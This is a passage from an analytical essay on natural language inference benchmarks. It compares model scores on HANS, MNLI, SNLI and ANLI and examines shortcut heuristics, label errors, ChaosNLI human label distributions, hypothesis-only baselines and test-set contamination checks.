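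Training has a similarly uneven effect. BERT scored 100% on every part of HANS after McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new sentences built from the same templates to its training data. When they left some templates out of the extra data, BERT scored 100% on the withheld sentences that swap subject and object, 39% on those like "The managers near the scientist shouted" (which doesn't entail "The scientist shouted"), and 0% on the non-entailed passives.

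### Eight prompted models

Yuan and colleagues ran the eight models from their MNLI test on 3,000 HANS items per heuristic, spread evenly over labels and templates. The table averages their results over the three heuristics, for the prompt without examples or reasoning.

| Model | Entailed | Non-entailed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.4% | 84.5% | 90.5% |
| Gemini Pro | 82.6% | 64.5% | 73.6% |
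| Mistral 7B | 53.5% | 82.0% | 67.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.2% | 60.8% | 63.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 98.2% | 16.3% | 57.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 68.8% | 43.1% | 56.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 70.1% | 37.3% | 53.7% |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 79.1% | 27.3% | 53.2% |

The last column gives a decent rough ranking of the models. It agrees with their MNLI scores on the top two and the bottom two, and the rank correlation is 0.79. The main disagreement is that Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B swap third and sixth place.

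The three Llama 2 models' average scores fall within four points of one another and don't follow model size, but their scores on individual categories differ much more. The 13B model's pattern of results is close to that of fine-tuned BERT. It gets 0.8% of non-entailed constituent pairs right, while the 7B model gets 25.4%.

Neither model can tell entailed constituent pairs from non-entailed ones. The 7B model answers "entailment" on 60.6% of the entailed pairs and 74.6% of the non-entailed pairs, so it gives that answer more often when it is wrong. The 13B model does so on 95.9% and 99.2%. The 7B model gets more of the non-entailed pairs right because it answers "entailment" less often, which is not evidence that it understands the sentences better.

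Part of this is the answer bias the models showed on MNLI. Llama 2 13B and ChatGLM3-6B leaned towards entailment there, and both do far better on the entailed half of HANS. Mistral 7B leaned towards neutral, which counts as non-entailment on HANS, and it does far better on the non-entailed half. Llama 2 7B doesn't fit this pattern, since it favoured neutral on MNLI but favours entailment on HANS.

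Accuracy now also differs between the heuristics. Lexical overlap, where BERT scored 16% on the non-entailed pairs, has become easy for good models. GPT-4 got between 99% and 100% with all four prompts, and Gemini Pro and Mistral 7B got over 96% with the plain one, so these pairs can no longer separate strong models. GPT-4 was weakest on subsequence pairs, scoring 73.5% with the plain prompt and 61.3% with reasoning. Some of these pairs are hard for people too, because they contain sentences like "Before the actors presented the professors advised the manager", which most readers have to read twice.

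Models can still make the mistake HANS tests for when they write out their reasoning. Given the premise "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers", Gemini Pro wrote in its analysis that the hypothesis "The professor recommended the bankers" merely restated the premise, and answered "entailment".

### Do larger models rely more on shortcuts?

Yuan and colleagues conclude that they do, at least when the models answer without reasoning first. If so, HANS would rank stronger models below weaker ones. Their evidence comes from the Llama families. The Llama 2 scores follow, with the entailed score first and the non-entailed second.

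| Prompt | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70 / 37 | 98 / 16 | 69 / 43 |
| Three examples | 59 / 56 | 92 / 24 | 100 / 3 |
| Reasoning | 66 / 41 | 55 / 58 | 72 / 47 |
| Reasoning and examples | 71 / 38 | 66 / 40 | 75 / 53 |

The second row strongly supports the claim. With three examples in the prompt, the score on non-entailed pairs falls from 56% for the 7B model to 24% for the 13B model and 3% for the 70B model, which labels almost every pair entailment. The first row doesn't support the claim, because with the plain prompt the 70B model beats the 7B model on the non-entailed pairs of all three heuristics, and only the 13B model breaks the trend. With reasoning, the 70B model has the best average of the three models.

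So the claim depends heavily on the prompts with examples, and the choice of examples matters a great deal. The three examples came from MNLI, but the models are very unlikely to have picked up the overlap rule from them. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (Zhang and Pavlick, 2025) reports that every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise in only 0.6% of MNLI training pairs, so three random examples would almost never include such a pair. More likely, the examples shifted the models' general preference among the labels or brought out a tendency they already had.

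Yuan and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on HANS separately with examples from MNLI and from HANS. The MNLI examples lowered its score on non-entailed cases from 61% to 24%. With the HANS examples, that score stayed at 61%, and its score on entailed cases rose from 65% to 83%.

The newer Llama 3 models support the claim somewhat better. With the plain prompt, the 8B and 70B models tie at about 71% overall on HANS, although the 70B model is 12 points ahead on MNLI. On non-entailed constituent pairs, the 70B model scores 11.1% and the 8B model 40.1%. Answer bias can't explain all of this gap, since the 70B model is only five points ahead on the entailed constituent pairs. But the gap is again a result on five templates, and with reasoning the 70B model scores 71.6% on the non-entailed pairs, three points more than the 8B.

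Madaan and colleagues found the opposite order. When the prompt included at least one example, Llama 3.1 405B beat the 70B model on HANS, and the 70B beat the 8B. They report only overall accuracy, but a constant preference for one answer cannot lift accuracy above 50%, so a model well above that must be telling some of the pairs apart. Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict. Yuan's team tested chat models with a three-label question, whereas Madaan's team tested base models with a choice of two letters and apparently drew the prompt examples from HANS. Judging by GPT-3.5's results, the source of the examples alone could account for much of the conflict.

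GPT-4 also counts against a general rule, since it is almost certainly the largest of the eight models in Yuan's test and has the highest score on non-entailed examples. I think the evidence supports at most the claim that some larger chat models are easier to push into answering "entailment" regardless of the correct label.

### Scores since 2024

The newest published HANS score for a prompted model seems to be GPT-4o's 82%, reported by Min and colleagues in 2025. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis left HANS out of their November 2026 comparison, so there are no HANS scores to compare with the MNLI and ANLI scores of Qwen3.8, Grok 4.7 and the other models they tested.

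GPT-4o scored 82%, below the older GPT-4's average of 90%. The two figures come from different prompts and different selections of items, so they don't show that GPT-4o is worse. An 82% total could also mean 100% on entailed pairs and 64% on the others, the reverse, or anything in between.

Min and colleagues then added to each prompt a graph of the meaning of both sentences, in a notation that records who did what to whom. GPT-4o's score rose five points to 87% on HANS but fell from 91% to 75% on MNLI. The graphs exaggerated small differences between similar sentences, which pushed the model towards answering "no". This helped on HANS because it is full of near-identical sentences with different meanings. The model gained those five points without understanding the sentences any better, although a gain that size on 30,000 items looks like overwhelming evidence of improvement.

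Researchers who fine-tune small classifiers still use HANS regularly because they know which shortcut they are trying to remove. Zhang and Pavlick fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on MNLI and then on artificial data in which all the entailed pairs, and no others, had full word overlap. Accuracy on HANS's non-entailed lexical overlap pairs dropped towards zero, as expected if HANS detects reliance on word overlap.

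Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, had a language model propose surface patterns in MNLI, tested which ones a classifier depended on, and retrained the classifier to rely on them less. The best method raised BERT from 52.4% to 65.0% on HANS and RoBERTa from 74.5% to 78.6%. BERT's result had a standard deviation of 4.4 points across three training runs that differed only in their random starting point, so a single run could easily be misleading. HANS also separates the two encoders much more widely than MNLI does. After one of the simpler methods, RoBERTa led by 3.5 points on MNLI and 14 on HANS.

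### Reading a gap between two models

A gap between two models on HANS is most convincing when the better model leads on both entailed and non-entailed pairs, because a preference for one label could not produce both leads. GPT-4 beat Gemini Pro on both kinds of pairs for each of the three heuristics, by 2 to 33 points.

Llama 2 13B and 70B differ by only 1.3 points in total HANS score but by 27 points on the non-entailed half, because the 70B model's higher score there is mostly offset by a lower score on the entailed half. Reporting only the non-entailed half, the usual measure of shortcut use, would make the 70B model look far more robust, while reporting only the total would make the two look equal and hide that the 13B model answers "entailment" to nearly everything.

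A model's lead on both halves of HANS may still come from a few templates, and readers can't check this from published totals. The HANS scoring script already prints accuracy for each of the thirty templates, so reporting these figures would take little extra work. If the stronger model leads on most templates, the gap probably reflects a better grasp of sentence structure, but a lead that comes entirely from three templates may be little evidence of how the models compare on other kinds of sentences.

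## How much of the remaining error is in the labels?

HANS labels are set by the templates that generate its examples, while SNLI, MNLI and ANLI labels depend on the judgments of a few crowd workers. Some of those judgments were mistakes, and others could reasonably have gone another way. A model that reads such an item sensibly may still be marked wrong, so no model can close the whole gap between today's best scores and 100%.

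### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose a share e of the labels is wrong at random, with each of the other two labels equally likely to stand in for the right one. A model with true accuracy a earns a point in two ways. It can answer correctly on a correctly labelled item, which happens with probability a(1 − e). It can also answer wrongly and happen to match the wrong label, which has probability (1 − a) × e/2. Together these give

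measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a) × e/2 = (1 − 1.5e) × a + e/2

If a fraction e of the labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 1 − e. If those errors are random and independent of the models' mistakes, they multiply every true gap between two models by 1 − 1.5e. When e is 10%, a model with true accuracy a has a measured accuracy of 0.85a + 0.05.

| True accuracy | Measured accuracy with 10% wrong labels |
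|---|---|
| 33.3% (guessing) | 33.3% |
| 60% | 56.0% |
| 80% | 73.0% |
| 90% | 81.5% |
| 95% | 85.8% |
| 100% | 90.0% |

Random label noise of this size shrinks a true gap of five points to a measured gap of 4.25, which is a mild loss for a large test. If the smallest measured gap MNLI can detect, given sampling error, is 0.9 points, the smallest true gap it can detect is about 1.1. The noise is misleading mostly about how much room is left, since a model at 90% seems to have ten points to gain but has none.

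Real label errors, though, cluster on hard items, which are also the items where strong models differ. If 30% of the labels on those items are wrong, the measured gap between two models there is only 55% of the true gap. Label errors can also be predictable, so a model fine-tuned on hundreds of thousands of pairs from the same crowd workers can learn their habits, including their mistakes, and score above 1 − e.

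### How well do people do?

The human baselines are 92.0% on matched MNLI and 89.0% on SNLI, so ordinary readers probably find about one label in ten hard to reproduce. Models could score higher than these baselines, since people get tired and misread sentences.

ANLI seems to have no comparable baseline, only the judgments of the two or three people who checked each item during collection. Their checks mattered more than they would have on SNLI, because selecting items that fool a good model also selects for bad labels. If workers write 1,000 hypotheses and 30 have a label most people would reject, a model that is right on 90% of the 970 sound items fails on 97 of them. It is also marked wrong on perhaps 27 of the 30 bad ones. Bad labels therefore rise from 3% of the items written to 22% of the items that fooled the model. The checkers should catch most of the bad labels, but they are less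 likely to catch items on which readers reasonably disagree. Nobody knows how many such items remain, so we can't say how much of Grok 4.7's 22% error on ANLI a better model could remove.

### A hundred labels per item

The evidence is much better for SNLI and MNLI. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduced ChaosNLI, the collection of items with 100 labels each that Madaan and colleagues also used. Its SNLI and matched MNLI items are the development items on which only three of the five original annotators had picked the gold label.

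The researchers screened workers to keep careless answers out of the data. About 40% of applicants for the SNLI and MNLI items failed an entry test of five easy questions. For those who passed, one item in ten was a hidden check on which at least 95% of an earlier group had agreed. Anyone whose accuracy on these checks fell below 75% had to stop.

Some of the original labels were mistakes. One SNLI caption describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis says that she is listening to music. The original annotators chose entailment by three votes to two, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose neutral. Other examples had no right answer. One caption describes someone gliding under a huge parachute, and the hypothesis says that the person is "falling to safety". The new annotators split 50 to 50 between entailment and neutral.

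The new majority differed from the old label on 32% of the MNLI subset and 25% of the SNLI subset. The items where they differed make up about 5% and 4% of the full development sets. The other items, on which four or five of the original annotators agreed, presumably contain far fewer errors.

Nie and colleagues also had a separate crowd of 100 people label 200 items from each subset. On MNLI, that crowd's majority matched the original label only 66% of the time. At that rate, a crowd of 100 would lose about 5.5 points on the full matched section from these disputed items alone. The best prompted models in 2026 lose between 9 and 11 points there, so the crowd's expected loss is roughly half as large as the models' remaining error.

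The fine-tuned encoders had already come close to this limit. RoBERTa-Large got 67% on the MNLI subset, matching the second crowd. About 520 of its roughly 900 errors on the whole section were in this subset, the sixth of the section on which the original annotators had split three to two.

### Forty mistakes by Llama 3.1 405B

Madaan and colleagues looked for the same thing in 40 MNLI items that Llama 3.1 405B had answered "incorrectly", and found some ambiguity or room for interpretation in every one. In one item, the premise is "I thought working on Liddy's campaign would be better than working on Bob's", and the hypothesis is "I thought I would like working on Liddy's campaign the best". The official label is neutral, presumably because there could be a third campaign. Llama chose entailment, as did 66 of the 100 ChaosNLI annotators, while 32 chose neutral and 2 chose contradiction.

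The mismatch can also favour the model. For the premise "Sorry but that's how it is" and the hypothesis that there are no apologies about it, Llama got credit for answering "contradiction", although more annotators chose "entailment" (48 to 40).

With a sample of only 40 items, the true share of clear mistakes could be as high as about 7% even if none of the 40 is one. The examples in the paper all come from ChaosNLI. If the other items do too, some ambiguity was certain in advance, because the first annotators disagreed on every ChaosNLI item from MNLI. The researchers also don't report reading 40 items that the model got right, and a reader who looks for ambiguity in MNLI will find it there as well. *MERGE* (2025) reports a less extreme figure. Of the 30 items in SNLI and MNLI that every NLI model tested got wrong, 66% had high label variation.

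### What happens when the labels change

If a model's answers are often better than the original labels, its score should rise when the crowd's majority label replaces the original. The table shows this for the six models, with three reference points from Nie and colleagues.

| | MNLI subset, original labels | MNLI subset, crowd majority | SNLI subset, original labels | SNLI subset, crowd majority |
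|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common label | 45.1% | 46.3% | 44.7% | 53.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.5% | 51.0% | 55.3% | 55.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57.7% | 67.5% | 60.4% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 64.0% | 69.7% | 64.6% | 67.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 50.0% | 53.2% | 49.5% | 48.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 54.0% | 51.5% | 63.1% | 64.3% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 60.2% | 67.0% | 64.9% | 67.8% |
| RoBERTa-Large, fine-tuned | 67.4% | 63.5% | 74.9% | 78.7% |
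| Second crowd of 100 (200 items) | 66% | 86% | 77.5% | 94% |

With the new majority labels, the six language models gain an average of 4.1 points on MNLI, from 55.9% to 60.0%, and less than a point on SNLI. Madaan and colleagues report lower averages, but those don't match the rows in their own table. The average on alphaNLI hardly changes, although the new majority changed 11% of its labels.

On MNLI, fine-tuned RoBERTa scores 3.4 points above the largest Llama under the original labels and 6.2 points below it under the crowd's new labels. All nine encoders that Nie and colleagues tested lost accuracy on this subset under the new labels. The encoders had trained on the original labels, and had probably learned some of the original annotators' habits along with the task.

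Relabelling widens some gaps between the language models, narrows others, and changes the models' order. If a third of the old labels had been wrong at random, correcting them should have roughly doubled every gap. On MNLI, the gap between Llama 8B and 70B does double, from 8.2 points to 16.6. But the gap between 70B and 405B falls from 6.4 points to 2.1, which is within the noise, and Mixtral 8x7B drops below Mistral 7B. On SNLI, the gap between 8B and 70B shrinks and the gap between 70B and 405B widens. So better labels do not reveal one clear ordering of the models.

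In the last row, which matters most for the question of saturation, Llama 405B scores almost as high as the second crowd against the original MNLI labels. Against the second crowd's labels, it scores 16 points lower than that crowd, so a good part of the error on these items is the model's own.

Newer models have not closed this gap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, scored nine models on 1,000 of the MNLI items against the crowd's majority label. Qwen3-32B had the lowest error rate (28.2%), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 (31.7%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (32.4%). GPT-4o (35.4%) and GPT-4o mini (35.6%) had nearly the same error rate, so cleaner labels did not help separate them. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, and about half of those shared mistakes came from answering "contradiction" too readily. Disputed labels can't easily explain a bias toward one answer that all nine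 models share.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 models in the same way, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The majority vote of the five most accurate models matched the crowd's on 73% of the MNLI items, 87% of the SNLI items and 94% of the alphaNLI items. The second human crowd matched it on 86%, 94% and 97%, though on a different and smaller sample. Models have little room left to improve on alphaNLI, but there seems to be a good deal on the disputed MNLI items, as long as we score against a hundred people instead of five.

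### Annotation errors and honest disagreement

Even 100 labels for an item don't show why the minority disagreed. Some of the 32 people who chose neutral for the Liddy item had a reason, and others may have clicked carelessly. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure for telling these cases apart. Four trained annotators labelled 500 MNLI items from ChaosNLI, choosing one or more labels per item and writing a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, the same four people read all the explanations without names and judged whether each one made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label as an error if the people who had chosen it now rejected all their own explanations for it.

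In one item, the premise is that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for a preprint, and the hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose neutral because the premise gives no upper limit. One chose entailment and another chose contradiction, but both withdrew their labels in the second round, leaving neutral as the only valid label.

In the first round, annotators gave the 500 items 878 labels, counting each different label once per item. They later withdrew 129 of these, or 15%. That left 749 valid labels, or 1.5 per item, so much of the disagreement remained. Under a stricter rule that requires at least two of the other three annotators to accept an explanation, 1.28 labels per item remain. A test with one right answer per item will therefore mark some defensible answers as wrong, whichever label it uses. However, these 500 items are among the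 most disputed in MNLI, and the study doesn't measure how many of MNLI's original labels are errors.

Finding the errors automatically is difficult. When GPT-4 was given the explanations and ranked the labels by how likely they were to be errors, 46 of its top 100 were real errors. Picking 100 at random would have found about 15. Correcting MNLI from such a list would change a correct label about as often as a wrong one. *EVADE* (2025) also uses language models to write and check the explanations, which would make the method cheaper.

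Nobody seems to have relabelled MNLI or ANLI in 2025 or 2026. The closest work concerns FOLIO, a set of English logic problems paired with logical formulas. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) found errors in about 42.5% of the 275 FOLIO items it checked, and correcting FOLIO and a similar set raised the accuracy of leading models by 11 to 23 points. Experts can verify the answers to logic problems more easily than MNLI labels, so relabelling MNLI would probably leave more labels in dispute. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis avoided such disputes in the new items they wrote for their 2026 study by keeping only those on which every volunteer's label matched the intended one.

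### Scoring models against the spread of human answers

Instead of picking one label for the Liddy item, we could ask how close a model's probabilities come to the human split of 66%, 32% and 2%. Researchers usually measure this with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If p is the human distribution, q the model's, and m the average of the two, then

JSD = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

where each sum runs over the three labels. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no label in common.

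If a model gives entailment 90%, neutral 8% and contradiction 2%, the average m is 78%, 20% and 2%. The first sum is 0.66 × log₂(0.66/0.78) + 0.32 × log₂(0.32/0.20) + 0 = −0.159 + 0.217 = 0.058. The second is 0.90 × log₂(0.90/0.78) + 0.08 × log₂(0.08/0.20) + 0 = 0.186 − 0.106 = 0.080. Adding half of each sum gives a divergence of 0.069. Some researchers report its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0.263 here.

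| Model's probabilities (entailment, neutral, contradiction) | Divergence | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, 28%, 2% | 0.001 | 0.04 |
| 90%, 8%, 2% | 0.069 | 0.26 |
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.161 | 0.40 |
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.195 | 0.44 |

The first, second and fourth models all predict entailment, so accuracy can't separate them. The model that is certain of the majority answer scores worse than one that spreads its probability evenly, because the measure penalizes overconfidence heavily.

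Madaan and colleagues found that larger Llama and Mistral models come closer to the human distributions than smaller ones, and that the divergence of the two models they trained themselves fell steadily during training. All the models remained much further from the human distribution than two groups of 100 people are from each other. The abstract, including in the version published in 2025, mistakenly describes the similarity between models and people, rather than the divergence, as much higher than that between two human groups.

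Five years earlier, Nie and colleagues concluded that larger models are not always closer to the human distribution, and that closeness to it has no apparent connection with accuracy. Their distances for the base and large versions of two encoders are below.

| | MNLI subset | SNLI subset | alphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every label | 0.302 | 0.383 | 0.321 |
| BERT, base / large | 0.306 / 0.315 | 0.235 / 0.230 | 0.321 / 0.306 |
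| RoBERTa, base / large | 0.307 / 0.311 | 0.229 / 0.221 | 0.239 / 0.213 |
| Second human crowd | 0.070 | 0.061 | 0.042 |

The conflict appears only on MNLI, where the larger model is further from people's labels by less than 0.01 and every encoder does about as well as assigning equal probability to each label. On SNLI and alphaNLI, the large version beats the base version in both families.

How the models learned the task probably explains much of the rest. Nie and colleagues fine-tuned their encoders on more than 900,000 pairs with a single label each, which rewards a model for putting nearly all its probability on one answer. A bigger network can learn to do this more thoroughly. DistilBERT, the least accurate encoder on the MNLI subset, came closest to people on a second measure that penalizes overconfidence even more. The Llama and Mistral base models had learned only to predict the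 next word, which rewards matching how often each continuation occurs.

The range of sizes differs too. BERT's large version has about three times as many parameters as its base version, while Llama 405B has about fifty times as many as Llama 8B. Llama 8B barely beat always choosing the most common label, so part of the larger Llama models' lead in closeness may come from being able to do the task at all. That ability would not separate two strong models.

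A difference in units could also account for part of the improvement over BERT that Madaan and colleagues report. Nie and colleagues report distances, but Madaan and colleagues describe their figures as divergences. If Madaan and colleagues didn't take the square root before comparing, that alone would make their models look closer to people than BERT. The ordering of the Llama models by size would not change.

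Results for reasoning models are mixed. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning lowered the divergence of six of their seven models on MNLI and SNLI, and of all seven on alphaNLI. After reasoning, models with higher MNLI accuracy tended to be closer to people (rank correlation of about 0.75), but on SNLI the correlation was about zero. The MNLI divergences all fell between 0.072 and 0.083, so ranking the models by them depends on small differences. These values aren't comparable with earlier ones, because Chen's team divided each raw score by the sum of the scores instead of using the standard softmax.

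One result supports the measure. In the experiment where one model answered after reading another's reasoning, the choice of answering model explained almost none of the variation in accuracy on MNLI but 83% of the variation in divergence. A model's closeness to the spread of human labels may therefore be more stable than its accuracy.

Pooling models' answers doesn't reproduce the spread of human answers either. Li and colleagues treated the answers of their 32 models as if they came from 32 people and compared the resulting percentages with the crowd's. The pool came about as close to the crowd as 2.3 randomly chosen people would on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on alphaNLI. The researchers estimate that adding any number of similar models would raise the MNLI figure only to 2.4, because the models tend to differ from the crowd in the same direction.

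A model that perfectly matched the 100 ChaosNLI answers for each item would also reproduce the workers' mistakes. The workers got about 92% of the check items right, so some of their disagreement is carelessness, and the VariErr annotators withdrew 15% of their own labels after a second look. A better target would be the distribution of answers that people still defend on reflection, but VariErr has only four annotators and 500 items, too few to estimate that distribution well.

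## Do high scores come from shortcuts or from leaked test items?

Disputed labels arguably make strong models' scores too low. Scores can also be inflated, either because a model uses a shortcut, which is a surface feature of the wording that predicts the label, or because the test items were in its training data.

Suppose the premise is "The doctor paid the actor for the painting" and the hypothesis is "The doctor never paid the actor". A model may answer "contradiction" because it compared the two sentences, because it learned that crowd workers often used "never" when they had to write a false sentence, or because it is repeating an answer from its training data.

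These explanations lead to different predictions. If models remember test items, they should do better on items in their training data than on newly written ones. If they use shortcuts, new items should be just as easy as old ones, as long as the people who wrote them had the same writing habits.

### How much the hypothesis gives away

To measure shortcuts in the wording, researchers train a classifier on hypotheses and their labels, without the premises, and test it on new hypotheses. Without the premise, there is normally no way to tell whether a hypothesis follows from it, so if this hypothesis-only baseline is more accurate than always choosing the most common label, the wording must contain clues to the label or, occasionally, the hypothesis is implausible whatever the premise.

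Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used a simple classifier based only on words and pairs of neighbouring words. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a neural network on only the hypotheses of ten inference sets. The network did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them, by the widest margin on SNLI. Nie and colleagues later trained RoBERTa on hypotheses alone, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used word counts again in 2026.

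| Hypothesis-only classifier | SNLI | MNLI matched | ANLI rounds 1 / 2 / 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common label | 34.3% | 35.4% | 33.3% in each |
| Word counts, 2018 | 67.0% | 53.9% | not tested |
| Neural network, 2018 | 69.0% | 55.5% | not tested |
| RoBERTa, trained on SNLI and MNLI | 71.8% | 62.0% | 33.1% / 29.4% / 32.2% |
| RoBERTa, trained on ANLI as well | 71.4% | 60.2% | 49.7% / 46.3% / 42.8% |
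| Word counts, 2026 | not tested | 54.3% | 42.0% to 43.1% |

Gururangan and colleagues traced many of the clues to how workers wrote the sentences. To write a true sentence, workers often made the premise vaguer, turning a dog into an animal or dropping a number. For a neutral one, they added a purpose, a cause, or an adjective such as "tall" or "sad". For a false one, they used "nobody", "no" and "never", or said the people in the photo were sleeping. Length is also a clue, since half of SNLI's hypotheses with at least 12 tokens (words and punctuation marks) are neutral. The SNLI instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. The instructions' example, about two dogs in a field, has "animals outdoors" in the true sentence and "to catch a stick" in the neutral one.

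ANLI has fewer clues because its writers had to fool a model that had presumably learned them from SNLI and MNLI. A contradiction containing "never", for example, would rarely fool it. Accordingly, a RoBERTa trained only on SNLI and MNLI hypotheses scores at or below chance on all three rounds of ANLI. When it is also trained on ANLI's hypotheses, it learns weaker clues and reaches 42.8% on round 3 without the premises, compared with 44.4% for the same model with them.

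### Looking for the test items in the training data

Leaks are easy to find. *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2024) compiles 566 reports from 23 contributors. They found development or test items from SNLI, and from the GLUE suite that contains MNLI, in four large text collections often used for training: C4, the Pile, OSCAR and RedPajama. They did not report finding HANS in any of the four. The ANLI reports concern GPT-3 and models tuned on Flan, a collection of older language tasks rewritten as instructions. The paper counts any overlap above 0% as contamination, so a report may involve only a handful of items.

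Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, proposed a way to estimate whether such overlap raises scores. Researchers measure how much of each test item's text also occurs in the training data and treat items above a chosen threshold as contaminated. The estimated performance gain is the model's accuracy on all items minus its accuracy on the clean ones. If a model scores 80% on 10,000 items and 79% on the 8,000 clean ones, the estimated gain is one point, and the model must have scored 84% on the other 2,000.

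Madaan and colleagues applied this test to the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models they had trained themselves, whose training data they could search. They scored each item by the percentage of its tokens that fall within an eight-token sequence also found in that data. HANS had almost no matches. At low thresholds, large parts of SNLI and MNLI counted as contaminated, but the estimated gain stayed close to zero. Nearly every ANLI item had at least one match, and the estimated gain rose sharply at the lowest threshold. Madaan and colleagues attribute this rise to having so few clean ANLI items left for comparison, because the estimate moved erratically as the number of clean items grew. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a similar problem on other tests, where eight-token overlap flagged too many items for a good estimate.

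Matches between test items and training data are common because the premises come from public text. A Flickr caption or a Wikipedia passage can be in the training data without its hypothesis or its label, and a model can't get the answer from the premise alone.

The near-zero gains suggest that leaked items did little to raise scores, but this evidence is weaker than it seems. The 8B model never rose above chance on SNLI, MNLI or HANS in that training run, so it had no inflated score to detect, and only the 70B model's result is informative for those sets. Madaan and colleagues measured contamination by the sum of all matches in an item, but Singh and colleagues found that the longest matching run is a better sign of harmful contamination. The method is also correlational, so a difference in difficulty between clean and contaminated items could hide a gain or create a false one.

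Training data can lead a model to wrong answers even if it contains no test items. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM-540B on sentence pairs whose premises had been altered at random. For example, "George Bush resided in Texas" does not entail that he is a politician from Texas, although he is. Each model was also asked separately whether the hypothesis was true. Models were 1.9 to 2.2 times as likely to wrongly label a hypothesis as entailed when they had labelled it true as when they had not. McKenna and colleagues took this as a sign that the statement had appeared in the models' training data, though they did not search any.

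The bias can raise or lower a score, depending on whether true statements happen to carry the entailment label. On one set of short factual sentences, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 where the bias agreed with the label and 10.8 where it didn't, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. McKenna and colleagues did not test SNLI, MNLI, HANS or ANLI. The bias probably has almost no effect on SNLI scores, because no training text can confirm that an unnamed man in a photo is asleep. ANLI is more exposed because many of its passages are about real people. A model's training text may confirm a hypothesis that the passage leaves open, and the bias would then lower the score because the correct label is neutral.

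### Deleting the nouns

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis compared the two explanations by damaging the test items. In their main experiment, a program uses part-of-speech tags to delete all the nouns from both sentences. The pair about the doctor becomes "The paid the for the" and "The never paid the". People find many such pairs difficult or impossible to label, but here "never" still points to contradiction.

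Models start from different scores on intact items, so the researchers report the share of above-chance performance that a model retains:

R = 100 × (score on damaged items − chance) / (score on intact items − chance)

R is 100 if the damage does not lower a model's accuracy and 0 if accuracy falls to chance. OLMo 3 32B has a centred accuracy of 90.8% on MNLI, which drops 17.5 points to 73.3% when the nouns are removed. Its R is therefore 100 × (73.3 − 33.3) / (90.8 − 33.3) = 70. On ANLI's first round, its accuracy falls from 74.0% to 42.5%, so R is 23.

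| System | MNLI, no nouns | ANLI, no nouns | MNLI, words shuffled | ANLI, words shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 72 | 24 | not given | not run |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 | 52 | 2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 | 52 | 2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 | 46 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 | 46 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 | 42 | 21 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 | 32 | 18 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasoning) | 43 | 38 | not given | not given |
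| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 | not given | not given |

When nouns are removed, models that answer directly keep 36% to 72% of their above-chance performance on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Size makes little difference, judging by the two OLMo models. Centring matters a good deal because damaged input pushes models towards a single answer. DeepSeek gave the same label to 87% of the MNLI items without nouns, and its R would be 22 instead of 49 with raw accuracy. The Mistral and Grok figures use raw accuracy, so they are probably too low.

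Grok 4.7 is the exception to the pattern. Its 43% on MNLI is ordinary, but its 38% on ANLI is nine points higher than any other system's. It is also the only model that reasoned before answering, though one small sample can't show whether reasoning caused the higher score.

Shortcuts may not explain all of the contrast between MNLI and ANLI. Many ANLI items depend on a name, a date or an amount, so deleting words should affect them more. When the program deleted only numbers, the four models with public weights kept 96% to 98% on MNLI and 65% to 71% on ANLI.

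### Three checks for contamination

MNLI is old and widely copied, so memorization could also explain why models score so well on it when its nouns are removed. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for signs of memorization in three ways.

A model that has memorised a test should be unusually good at guessing a word masked in one of its items. With one word masked in each item, Qwen3.8-27B recovered 56% of the masked words in MNLI, but mostly by copying them from the other sentence in the item. When only words that occur nowhere else in the item were masked, the figure fell to 29%, within the 27% to 34% range for the three ANLI rounds.

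They also measured the probabilities the models gave to each item's least likely words, which tend to be higher in memorised text. By this measure, ANLI's first two rounds were the most familiar to OLMo 3 32B of all the tasks, and MNLI was much less familiar. Those rounds use Wikipedia passages, which were presumably in OLMo's training data. Qwen showed no such pattern.

Finally, they searched OLMo's public training data for runs of 13 words from the items.

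| Set | Premises found | Long hypotheses found |
|---|---|---|
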